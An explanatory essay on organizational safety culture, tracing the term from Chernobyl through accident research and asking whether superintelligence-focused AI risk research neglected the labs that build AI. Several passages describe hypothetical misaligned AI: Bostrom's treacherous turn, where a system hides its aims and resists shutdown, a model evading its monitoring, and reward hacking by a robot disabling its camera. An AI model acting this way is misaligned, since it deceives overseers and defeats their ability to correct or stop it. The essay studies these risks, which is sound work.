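# Organizational safety culture and its neglect in superintelligence-focused AI risk research

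## What safety culture is, and what the objection claims

Safety culture is the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety when it conflicts with other aims. The idea comes from the nuclear industry. Since about 2018, some engineers and governance researchers have used it to criticize one part of AI safety research. They argue that research premised on a future superintelligence focuses on the machine's mind and overlooks the organization that builds it, including what the company rewards, how it decides to release a system, who can stop a launch, and what happens to employees who bring bad news.

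A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and much of the research on its risks began as reasoning about a machine that nobody had built. The central worry is that such a system might pursue a goal its makers had specified slightly wrong, and that nobody could then correct it.

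An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a future in which people survive but can never regain control of their affairs. Concern about such a risk from AI has spread beyond philosophers. In 2023, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, *Affirmative safety*, 2024).

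Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. It is hard partly because developers train a modern system instead of writing out its behavior. They can reward only what they observe, and a system may earn the reward without having the goal they wanted. This problem is mostly about the system itself, but people decide whether to test it enough and whether to listen when a test goes badly.

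### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

On 26 April 1986 a power surge destroyed the fourth reactor of the Chernobyl nuclear station in Soviet Ukraine during a test of its turbogenerator. Four months later, at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, Soviet experts put nearly all the blame on operators who had broken the rules. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the agency's head, found the account plausible and introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its report on the meeting.

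People were using the phrase "safety culture" before anyone had settled its meaning. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which gives nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention that their significance warrants. On this definition, a plant full of careful individuals can still lack a safety culture, because the organization must have the attitude too. "Overriding" means that safety comes first when it conflicts with the production schedule. By 2016 the agency had removed the reference to nuclear plants, and the later version, in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), covers "protection and safety" in general.

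Meanwhile the panel had to revise its account of the accident. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), it conceded that some of the violations it had listed in 1986 had not been violations. For instance, it had believed that a rule forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts of thermal power. The panel now wrote that no such rule had existed, though one should have. It also gave much more weight to a flaw in the emergency shutdown rods that the Soviet delegation had not mentioned in Vienna. Shutdown rods are meant to lower reactivity, but these had graphite sections at their ends. When a fully withdrawn rod started down into the core, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of its channel and briefly raised the reactivity there.

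Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered this effect in 1983, but nobody corrected it. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had pointed to a related problem, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused that accident. The Soviet authorities had approved the reactor although it did not meet many of the country's own design requirements. The panel concluded that the Chernobyl accident "flowed from deficient safety culture" at the plant and throughout the organizations that designed, ran and regulated Soviet reactors. It still faulted the operators, who had failed to reach the planned 700 megawatts and then changed the test on the spot to run at 200. But within six years the same experts had come to attribute much of the accident to design institutes and government offices rather than the control room. Critics of superintelligence research want a similar shift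 in focus.

### Four ideas from accident research

Sociologists, psychologists and engineers developed the theory behind the term "safety culture", and they disagree with one another more than a reader would guess from AI papers that cite them together.

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Normal accident theory is his claim that complex, tightly coupled systems will have accidents whatever their operators do. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that operators cannot follow. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads from one part to the next before anyone can step in. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites Perrow's example of two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island whose conflicting readings added to the operators' confusion.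 On this view, reorganizing does not help much, because giving decisions to local staff loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralizing decisions reduces complexity but tightens the coupling. Although the theory is about organizations, it offers little support for safety culture. If Perrow is right, good attitudes will not make a badly structured system safe, and the remedy is to build a different system or not to build one at all.

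A group at the University of California, Berkeley, went looking for exceptions. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, began from the prevailing conclusion that most organizations running such systems will at some point fail spectacularly, and then described flight operations on aircraft carriers, where crews worked under extreme conditions and mostly did not fail. The group also studied American air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. A high-reliability organization, in the sense that grew out of this work, is one that runs a hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld listed five attributes of such organizations in 1999. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich explains them in a short note, Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial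 Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*:

- Preoccupation with failure. Members assume that the system can fail in ways they have not yet seen. They study near misses, and they take a quiet period as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify interpretations. The organization keeps people with different training around so that any odd event gets more than one explanation, and it holds frequent adversarial reviews.
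- Sensitivity to operations. A small group always knows the present state of the system in detail and keeps asking whether known inputs account for what it is doing.
- Commitment to resilience. Teams rehearse surprises and practice improvising together.
- Under-specification of structures. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of an anomaly spreads through the whole organization instead of climbing a fixed reporting line.

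Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* describes a "buddy system" on aircraft carriers, in which one crew member carries out a task while a second watches. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever has the expertise, regardless of rank. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, but these totals don't show how much of the drop came from better organization rather than better aircraft or a smaller fleet.

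Roberts, one of the founders of this research, admits that it has a more basic weakness. In most studies, researchers pick organizations that already seem reliable and describe what they do. Without a comparison group of unreliable organizations, nobody can tell which of the five attributes produce reliability and which merely accompany it. Researchers also still disagree about what qualifies as a high-reliability organization, and the original team studied subunits, such as the flight deck, rather than whole organizations such as the Navy.

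According to one of the defining criteria that Roberts reprints, the organizations the Berkeley group studied hesitate to learn their main task by trial and error, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial". Writers on superintelligence have the same fear about the first system they fail to align. Unlike the Berkeley group, they went on to study the technology rather than the people who operate it.

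Williams and Yampolskiy report that Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile Perrow with the Berkeley group's high-reliability research by considering how organizations change over time. In this account, a reliable organization slowly drifts from its written procedures because shortcuts save effort and nothing goes wrong. Then an emergency requires all the parts to work closely together again, and the staff can no longer manage it. The Berkeley group describes the period of reliable operation and how organizations prolong it, while Perrow describes the failure that ends it. This reconciliation is sensible, and it makes Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable somewhat less worrying, because an accident is not a concern if it would take longer to arrive than the system will be in use.

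In the field's best-known model, proposed by the British psychologist James Reason, an organization places several defenses between a hazard and its possible victims, and each defense has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes open and close, and harm gets through when they happen to line up. Some holes are new mistakes by the people on the spot. Others are latent conditions, which are weaknesses in an organization that stay hidden until they combine with other failures to cause an accident. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, traces latent conditions to designers, builders, procedure writers and top managers, whose decisions may have been reasonable at the time.

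Reason's example of a fresh mistake is Chernobyl, where, he writes, the operators broke procedure and switched off one safety system after another. But eight years earlier, the IAEA panel had reviewed the three protections that the operators had supposedly disabled, and found that the procedures permitted disabling two of them and that the third was never disabled. The panel still thought the staff had treated such things too lightly. The correction helps Reason's theory more than it hurts it, because the same pages contain excellent examples of latent conditions. Under an arrangement made long before the night of the test, the equipment that calculated how much control the rods still had over the reactor stood about 50 meters from the operators' console and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

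Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the idea of a chain of failures. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is the standard modern statement of system safety, the engineering approach that treats safety as a property of the whole sociotechnical system rather than of its parts. Such a system includes a technology and the people, organizations and rules that build, run and oversee it. Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. Legislators set limits for regulators, regulators for companies, managers for operators, and operators for the machine, and each level needs reports from below to know whether its limits hold. An accident happens when a limit is missing or wrong, or when reports do not arrive or change nothing. This can happen even when every component works exactly as its designer specified. On this view, the important event in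 the Chernobyl accident was in 1983, when the discovery at Ignalina led to no new limit on how operators could position the rods.

According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, the assumptions in an accident model shape how investigators analyze an accident and therefore what they find. Heinrich's domino model of the 1930s, for example, traces an accident through five steps and puts the individual at the center of four of them, so investigators who use it will tend to find a person to blame. Similarly, a researcher who pictures an AI disaster as a contest between humanity and a hostile mind might look for its causes in that mind.

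### Culture, incentives, procedures and governance

Safety culture needs to be distinguished from incentives, formal procedures and governance, because the term easily expands to cover everything good about an organization and then explains nothing. Suppose a tester at an AI company finds, a week before release, that a model sometimes evades its monitoring. A bonus that depends on the launch date is an incentive. A rule that requires a written report and a signature is a formal procedure. Governance determines who may refuse to sign and which board, regulator or court that person answers to. Culture covers the rest, including whether the tester writes the report plainly or softens it, and whether the manager who reads it asks for details or tries to have the tester replaced.

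The IAEA panel drew these distinctions less sharply. It treated the framework that managers set up and the response of the staff as the two components of safety culture, and traced both back to national law. But it recognized that one part can fail while another is sound. It wrote that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically, that a plant that rewards only output will get it at the expense of safety, and that overly harsh punishment teaches staff to hide their errors. It also wrote that regulators need money, staff, powers and freedom from interference. A company might therefore have model procedures and a bad culture, or a committed staff and a board that overrules it, and each problem needs a different remedy.

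Measuring culture is harder than measuring the other three. The panel expected every organization to respond to its description with "But this is what we do already", so it proposed looking for visible traces, such as whether people follow the procedure when a quicker method is available, whether they report errors that had no apparent consequences, and how long safety systems stay out of service. These traces are usable, but looking for them has not produced agreement on the concept. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, acknowledges that no universal definition exists and lists several rivals, among them "the way we do things around here". After an explosion it is also easy to call the culture deficient, largely because the explosion happened. The diagnosis is more convincing when somebody makes it before the accident, or when, as with the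 shutdown rods, there is a record that people received a warning and set it aside.

### Three claims in one objection

The objection to superintelligence research makes three claims. The descriptive claim is that this research paid little attention to organizations. The causal claim is that the premise of superintelligence is the reason. The normative claim is that the omission was a mistake. The causal and normative claims both presuppose the descriptive one, but either could be true without the other. Researchers might have neglected organizations for reasons unrelated to superintelligence and still have been wrong to do so, or they might have neglected them because of the premise and been right.

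The descriptive claim is the easiest to check, since it concerns what people wrote. One could go through the main books and research agendas and see how much of them deals with the developer. Williams and Yampolskiy provide a small piece of evidence for the claim. They list the field's research problems as of 2021, including negative side effects, reward hacking (a system scoring well by exploiting a loophole), oversight, safe exploration, robustness, containment and value specification, and remark that all of these come down to getting a machine to do what its maker meant. None of the listed problems is about the maker. But a single list by two people is weak evidence, and their paper sets out to bring accident theory into the field. The result also depends on what counts as attention to organizations. A model of companies racing to build the first superintelligence is a study of incentives,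 and a proposal for an international regulator is a study of governance. If the early literature contains many of these, it did not ignore organizations, though it may still have ignored culture and the daily running of a laboratory.

The best evidence for the causal claim would be a text that argues from the premise to the neglect, for example by reasoning that a superintelligence would defeat any human precaution, so its makers' precautions hardly matter. Without such a text, one needs to compare superintelligence-focused researchers with those who study ordinary machine-learning failures without considering superintelligence. If the second group overlooks organizations just as thoroughly, the premise does not explain the neglect. The 2021 list hints at this, because several of its items apply to present systems as much as to future ones and are no more organizational than the rest. The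 neglect could also have arisen because the people who entered the field were mainly philosophers and computer scientists, and because for years there was hardly a company to observe. Authors who take extinction seriously and still study organizations also count against the claim. Wasil and colleagues, for example, include safety culture in the evidence a developer should have to present, but their paper dates from 2024, some years after the objection first appeared, so it tells us little about habits formed earlier.

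The normative claim is the hardest to test because it compares what researchers did with what they might have done. It gains support if organizational failures make a catastrophe noticeably more likely and outside research could have reduced those failures. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* reports that investigators keep finding similar causes behind accidents in quite different industries, so AI companies might be expected to share them. Cases in which an AI company knew of a problem and went ahead regardless would be stronger evidence, because they don't rely on an analogy with other industries. A defender of the current research focus can reply that a small field cannot study everything, and that even the most conscientious company won't know how to align a superintelligence if nobody does.

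The Chernobyl accident gives some support to both sides. A better attitude in the control room would not have changed the graphite's effect on reactivity, so in that respect the problem was technical. But the flaw had been known for three years, and it could have been fixed, since engineers modified the rods afterwards. Much of the disagreement depends on which kind of problem alignment is. The neglect of organizations looks like a serious error if AI companies will mostly face faults that their own staff have found and could repair. If nobody can find or repair the faults, researchers had better reasons to concentrate on the technical problem than their critics allow, although a company would still have to decide whether to run such a system.

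## Superintelligence research up to 2017 and the organization that builds the system

Three works shaped the small early literature on superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2008), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a chapter on AI for the Oxford collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. In December of that year MIRI released a technical agenda, then titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). In the later version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. The developers appear only in the last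 question, as people who will make mistakes.

### One critical trial

All three works rely on an argument that developers will get only one chance at the system that matters. It begins with the limits of testing. A system that reasons better than its designers will find plans they did not think of, and much weaker systems already do this. Soares and Fallenstein describe a search algorithm that was meant to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant. Good behavior in tests is therefore weak evidence about behavior elsewhere, and this evidence gets weaker as the system becomes more capable.

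A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody replaces the goal. A system whose goal is slightly wrong therefore has a reason to gather resources, resist correction, and hide both aims. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn," in which such a system behaves well while it is weak, because bad behavior would get it shut down, and stops behaving well once nobody can shut it down. If he is right, a spotless test record might come from a safe system or from a dangerous one that knows it could be shut down.

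Programmers correct an ordinary AI system by switching it off and changing its code. A system on its way to superintelligence could acquire new hardware, alter its own software or create other agents, leaving the programmers with what Soares and Fallenstein call "only dubious control". Yudkowsky imagined how fast this might happen. In his scenario, which he admitted he had made up, an AI works out how to design proteins, orders them by courier, and has the beginnings of molecular manufacturing in about a week. He used the scenario to argue that designers should assume the AI will have unlimited power, because a design that would hurt people under that assumption is faulty whether or not the AI ever gets that power.

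Developers can learn from mistakes with earlier systems, but they cannot undo a mistake with the first system that can resist correction. They must therefore give it the right goals, or at least make it willing to accept correction, before anyone runs it. In 2014 nobody knew how to do either, so these superintelligence researchers concluded that research should start with those two problems.

If there is only one trial, somebody must decide that the design is ready, and that person's incentives and sources of information matter more than they would if a failed attempt could be repeated. The conclusion that researchers should study goals and may leave the developer aside also assumes that knowledge is what is missing, and that a developer who has it will use it. The three works make this assumption to different degrees.

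### What each work assumes about the developer

Yudkowsky sorts strategies for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs one well-funded group, a majoritarian strategy needs most of the people involved, and a unanimous strategy needs everyone. He thinks unanimous strategies are hopeless and majoritarian ones slow. He remarks that raising a hundred million dollars is far easier than pushing through a global political change. He also thinks that the first AI to cross some threshold of intelligence will probably determine what happens next. In that case the task is local, since one group has to get what he calls Friendly AI right once, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

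In this research, the developer is a group that either understands the problem or does not. Yudkowsky divides possible failures into technical ones, where the AI does not work as its makers believe, and philosophical ones, where they succeed in building the wrong thing. Both kinds of failure involve a misunderstanding, so neither clearly covers a group that understood the danger and launched anyway because a competitor was close.

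Yudkowsky discusses regulation and professional learning, but he assigns them to a scenario he considers less likely, in which AI improves slowly and no single project can do worldwide damage. He writes that most researchers would not want to build an unfriendly AI and would copy one another's successes. A law could make them report their safety strategies publicly or penalize those whose systems caused harm. Yudkowsky, Salamon and their MIRI colleagues reasoned similarly about international agreements in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They considered a treaty to restrict AI development, expected it to be hard to enforce, and made AI with stable, benevolent motives the institute's main approach.

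Bostrom more explicitly separates two principal-agent problems, an economist's term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to do what you want. The first is between a project's sponsor and the people who carry it out, and the second is between the project and the superintelligence it creates. He points to familiar remedies for the first, including background checks, software version control, and oversight by several independent monitors and auditors. He argues that the second problem is new and spends the middle of the book on it, including chapters on containing the system, limiting its goals, and teaching it values.

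This is the closest any of the three works comes to stating a reason for leaving the organization out. Bostrom thought human failures were important but not new, and that management already had tools for them. Accident research gives some reason to doubt the second point, because Perrow was pessimistic about reorganization and it is uncertain which high-reliability practices work. Bostrom's two problems also omit the case in which sponsor and developers want the same thing and make the same mistake, as Soviet ministries and design institutes did with the Chernobyl reactor.

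Soares and Fallenstein give human error a larger role, but they address it through the design of the machine. They call mistakes in early AI systems inevitable and want agents that tolerate them. They call this property corrigibility: the agent reasons as if it may be flawed in dangerous ways and so accepts correction. One of their toy problems is to write preferences for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and has no incentive to press the button itself or to stop anyone from pressing it. They argue that simple penalties for manipulation do not work, since a clever agent would avoid whatever the programmers had defined as manipulation and manipulate them in other ways. Taylor (2016) extends this approach to machine-learning systems and treats the risk from "fallible human programmers" as another risk that a well-designed system should help to reduce. A safety engineer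 would see the appeal, because a reactor that tolerates its operators' mistakes is better than one that requires perfect operators. But the shutdown button still depends on people to leave it connected and be willing to press it.

The agenda also explains that its authors wanted problems that were specific to alignment, that few people were studying, that researchers could make progress on immediately, and that nobody could safely delegate to an AI. They left out program verification, the mathematical checking of software, because an active community was already working on it, although they call it "absolutely crucial". The same reasoning would justify leaving out reactor crews and flight decks. It does not quite justify leaving out AI laboratories, which hardly anyone was studying in 2014, but a technical agenda may fairly limit itself to technical questions.

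Soares and Fallenstein end their agenda by recalling a prediction from a 1994 paper that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them safe. They worry instead that society will fail to reject unsafe systems, or that somebody will believe a system is aligned when it is not. These worries raise institutional questions, such as who would hold the mistaken belief and who could overrule that person. Soares and Fallenstein respond by calling for more alignment research. They also warn that total control over a superintelligence would give unprecedented power to a few operators, but then largely set the matter aside.

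### Bostrom on strategy

The critics' descriptive claim fits these passages fairly well, but *Superintelligence* also covers more than the control problem. In chapter 14, Bostrom discusses strategy, including the order in which dangerous and protective technologies should arrive and the effects of competition between projects. He expects a race to make developers hurry and spend less on safety. He favors collaboration because it removes the hurry, makes violent conflict less likely, and spreads the benefits more widely. He also proposes a "common good principle" that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

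In his closing chapter, he suggests that AI researchers publicly commit themselves to safety and to the common good principle, and promise to do more as superintelligence comes nearer. He concedes that pious words will not make a dangerous technology safe, but hopes that minds may gradually follow them. This concerns safety culture, although he does not use the term. The discussion takes up about a paragraph in a book that devotes several chapters to the machine's motives, and he does not say how a laboratory would keep the promise once doing so became expensive.

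### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already modeled the competitive part of the argument mathematically. In their model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race. When it is small, a team can win by taking slightly fewer precautions.

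The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, neither knows its own capability or its rival's, and both begin at full safety. Each wins half the time and the AI always works, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its AI works nine times in ten. Its expected payoff rises to about 0.54, while its rival's falls to about 0.41. The rival has the same reason to cut, and each can keep gaining by cutting a little more until both reach s = 0.5. At that point, a team that went down to 0.4 alone would expect 0.238 instead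 of 0.25, and one that went back up to 0.6 alone would expect 0.243. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster is 50 percent, and each team expects half the payoff it would have had if both had stayed at full safety.

The general result comes from balancing the same two effects. When a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and a win in place of a loss is worth s × e. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now slightly more likely to fail, which costs ε/n. The two are equal when

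s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if that expression exceeds 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. More teams and more enmity both push safety down. When skill hardly matters at all, so that µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to the limit of 1, so weaker teams gamble more. If every capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team: it chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1. A comfortable leader can afford to be careful, and a leader with a rival close behind cannot. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for µ = 1:

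| Teams | Enmity e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams have no information about capabilities, which surprised the authors. A team that cannot tell whether it is behind has less reason to gamble. At lower enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous in this table than private knowledge. Extra teams raise the risk throughout the table, but they can lower it when skill matters more and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams gamble and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

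The authors recommend that teams merge, build trust and agree on common aims, and that researchers favor technical approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Secrecy about capabilities sometimes helps, but they warn that it also makes agreements harder to reach. They acknowledge that a fuller model would allow for enmity that varies between teams and for uncertain information.

This model is entirely about developers' incentives, but it treats each team as a single decision-maker that knows exactly how safe its system is. It therefore cannot represent a tester who softens a report, so that managers believe the safety level s is 0.9 when it is 0.6, or a fault like the one at Ignalina, which some engineers knew about and others did not. In the model, a team can become safer only by giving up speed. But a laboratory whose staff reported faults freely might find them earlier and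 gain safety with little delay, and that possibility is a large part of why people care about safety culture.

### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

A description of the laboratory itself came four years later. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, set out what a project would need in order to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with at least human-level ability across most intellectual work, without causing a catastrophe. He wrote the document in November 2017, but it went online only on 30 May 2022. The six dimensions are these:

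- Trustworthy command. The people who control the project, in law and in practice, deserve that control, which extends to any AGI it is running.
- Research closure. The project can keep its discoveries within a trusted group and does not publish by default.
- Strong operational security. Outsiders, including foreign intelligence services, cannot steal the code or learn enough to rebuild it quickly.
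- Common good commitment. Leaders and staff credibly intend to benefit everyone, both now and in the distant future.
- Alignment mindset. Somebody with real authority understands the problem deeply enough to invent new safeguards, and everyone on the project expects alignment to be very difficult and very dangerous.
- Requisite resources. The project has enough computing power, talent and unpublished insight to stay a year or more ahead of less cautious rivals.

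Yudkowsky grades performance as token, improving or adequate, and on some dimensions he adds higher levels called excellent or unrealistic. For security, the token level means strangers cannot wander through the building. At the improving level, the project encrypts its files and its staff sign confidentiality agreements. At the adequate level, a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the work quietly, the project has screened all its staff, and the code runs on isolated machines under guard. Military-grade security would count as excellent, but he doubts that a project could pursue it without falling under the control of people who do not meet the standard for trustworthy command.

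The grades for alignment mindset come closer to describing culture. At the token level, some leaders vaguely understand that an AI will not automatically do what they want, and have hired people to work on the problem. At the improving level, the safety group produces technical work that is neither obvious nor wrong, and the leaders expect alignment to take extra effort. At the adequate level, the project has realized that building an AGI is mostly a matter of aligning it. Its technical lead has almost unlimited political capital inside the organization, and the staff write down the assumptions the system's safety depends on and check whether they are still true.

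Yudkowsky's other grades show how demanding he was. A project has token command if the people in power do not reject the whole idea of aligning an AGI. Closure is adequate when every member agrees with it and information goes only to those who need it. Resources are adequate when the project is two years ahead of everyone else. He also thought that a merged project takes the weaker partner's grade, so joining a closed project to a half-open one produces a half-open one. This complicates the advice of Armstrong and colleagues, because a merger removes a competitor from the race but, on his account, may also leave the combined project less able to keep its work from the remaining competitors.

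MIRI's 2017 strategy summary gave a large role to the organization that builds the system. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. That would need a stable period in which humanity could decide what it wanted, which would need an end to the period of acute danger, which would probably need a limited and aligned AGI. To get one, an "operationally adequate" project would have to lead the field by enough to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI's criteria for such a project closely match the six dimensions, but also include heavy prioritization of alignment work. MIRI said it did not believe any existing project met all the criteria.

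In 2017 MIRI considered a sound organization necessary for survival and thought that none existed. It nevertheless directed its research at a later item in the same chain, steering the field toward kinds of AI that people could understand and align. This may have been sensible for a small group of mathematicians, but the institute most concerned about superintelligence had identified an organizational problem and left it to others, who could not read Yudkowsky's analysis for another four and a half years. Rob Bensinger, who published the document with Yudkowsky's consent, explained below the post that MIRI staff had long wanted to release it but had never produced a revision they were happy with.

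### How far the charge survives

By the end of 2017, leading superintelligence researchers had modeled the incentives of competing developers, argued for collaboration, worried about who would control the result, and drafted standards for a laboratory. The claim that early superintelligence research ignored organizations is therefore false if taken literally. A narrower criticism is stronger, because these works are mostly about relations between projects, or about threats from outside and from the top, such as rivals, spies and bad leaders. They contain little about how a well-meaning laboratory would learn that its own system was faulty. None of them describes a scheme for reporting near misses, a rule about who may halt a launch, or protection for an employee who brings bad news.

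Yudkowsky's advice on sharing information conflicts with the practice of high-reliability organizations. He wants information to reach only those who need it, because a leak could let a careless rival catch up. High-reliability organizations tell everyone about an anomaly, because nobody knows in advance who will be able to explain it. A strict need-to-know rule could leave staff as uninformed about earlier accidents as those at Chernobyl were. A compromise, such as open reporting inside a closed group, may be workable, but finding one requires recognizing the conflict first.

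Some later proposals cover what the six dimensions left out. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a team separate from the people who manage the risks estimate the probability of catastrophe at every development checkpoint. This resembles ordinary practice in hazardous industries, where the people responsible for a schedule should not be the only ones who judge its dangers. Alongside these internal checks, the proposal still addresses the older concerns, with plans for the theft of the model and for an adversary that builds AGI first.

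In a later discussion that MIRI published, Yudkowsky came close to saying that the premise of superintelligence was responsible for the gap. Asked whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties, he said technical. Even if the social situation were vastly better, he said, a few well-coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". This argument starts from the premise and gives organizations a low priority, but it relies on the number of possible builders rather than on the idea that a superintelligence would defeat any precaution. A careful laboratory gains some time, but that time helps little if nobody knows how to use it.

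The argument is serious, and later authors have defended putting technical work first on similar grounds. But it cannot explain the whole gap, because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which dealt with accidents in ordinary machine learning, also concentrated on the system. The technical program has also done poorly by its authors' own standard. Bensinger wrote in 2022 that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and that it was progressing too slowly for the time they thought was left. This weakens the assumption that researchers would gain the missing knowledge before the systems were built, though it does not show that studying laboratories would have achieved more.

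## The objection takes shape among engineers and governance researchers, 2018–2021

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an agenda for preventing accidents in machine learning. They deliberately set superintelligence aside, writing that accidents can be discussed without such extreme scenarios and that dwelling on such scenarios can lead to speculation that lacks precision. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. The paper therefore offers a rough test of the claim that the premise of superintelligence made researchers overlook organizations.

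They mostly overlooked organizations anyway. They define an accident as unintended and harmful behavior that emerges when developers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process, or make other mistakes in implementing machine learning. They then describe five research problems:

- Negative side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
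- Reward hacking. The robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own camera.
- Scalable oversight. Nobody can afford to ask the office staff about every object the robot wants to throw away, so it has to behave well on little feedback.
- Safe exploration. The robot may try out mopping techniques, but it must not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift. The robot learned to clean in one kind of building and now works in another, where its habits do damage.

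Carelessness is something people do, so the definition could cover the developer's conduct. But all five problems concern how to build a better robot rather than why a team might skip a test. The paper also reviews neighboring fields, none of which studies how organizations prevent accidents. The groups it lists include the engineers who formally verified the American aircraft collision avoidance system, the "futurist community" around MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and researchers who work on privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy.

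### Real accidents in the robot's categories

Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, looked for real failures that matched three of the five problems. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), cites nothing later than 2020, so the criticism is probably several years older than its date.

Self-driving cars are an example of the safe exploration problem, because companies collect training data by driving unfinished systems on public roads. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Early press coverage focused on the software's failure to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. The operator, who was in the car to take over in such a case, was looking at a phone. AI researchers already called this problem "absent supervision" and might have proposed a backup for inattentive operators. Uber already had such a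 backup, which let managers review how operators had behaved on past trips, but managers "rarely did so". According to Raji and Dobbe, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

The other car crash they discuss killed a Tesla driver near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The car's Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, so it neither braked nor gave a warning. The driver could have taken over at any moment, a property researchers call safe interruptibility. But Tesla judged whether drivers were paying attention by how they handled the steering wheel, which the safety board found ineffective. The board also found that the driver relied too heavily on the automation and did not understand its limits. The shutdown button in Soares and Fallenstein's toy problem also depends on a person who is paying attention and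 understands the system's limits.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations that led to a class action over the exposure of customers' private records. No system departed from its designer's intent. Netflix stood to gain from better recommendations, while its customers bore the risk. American law protects video records unusually well, and Netflix canceled the contest after the lawsuit. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have compromised without that legal pressure. The case illustrates problems of incentives and governance but provides little evidence about culture.

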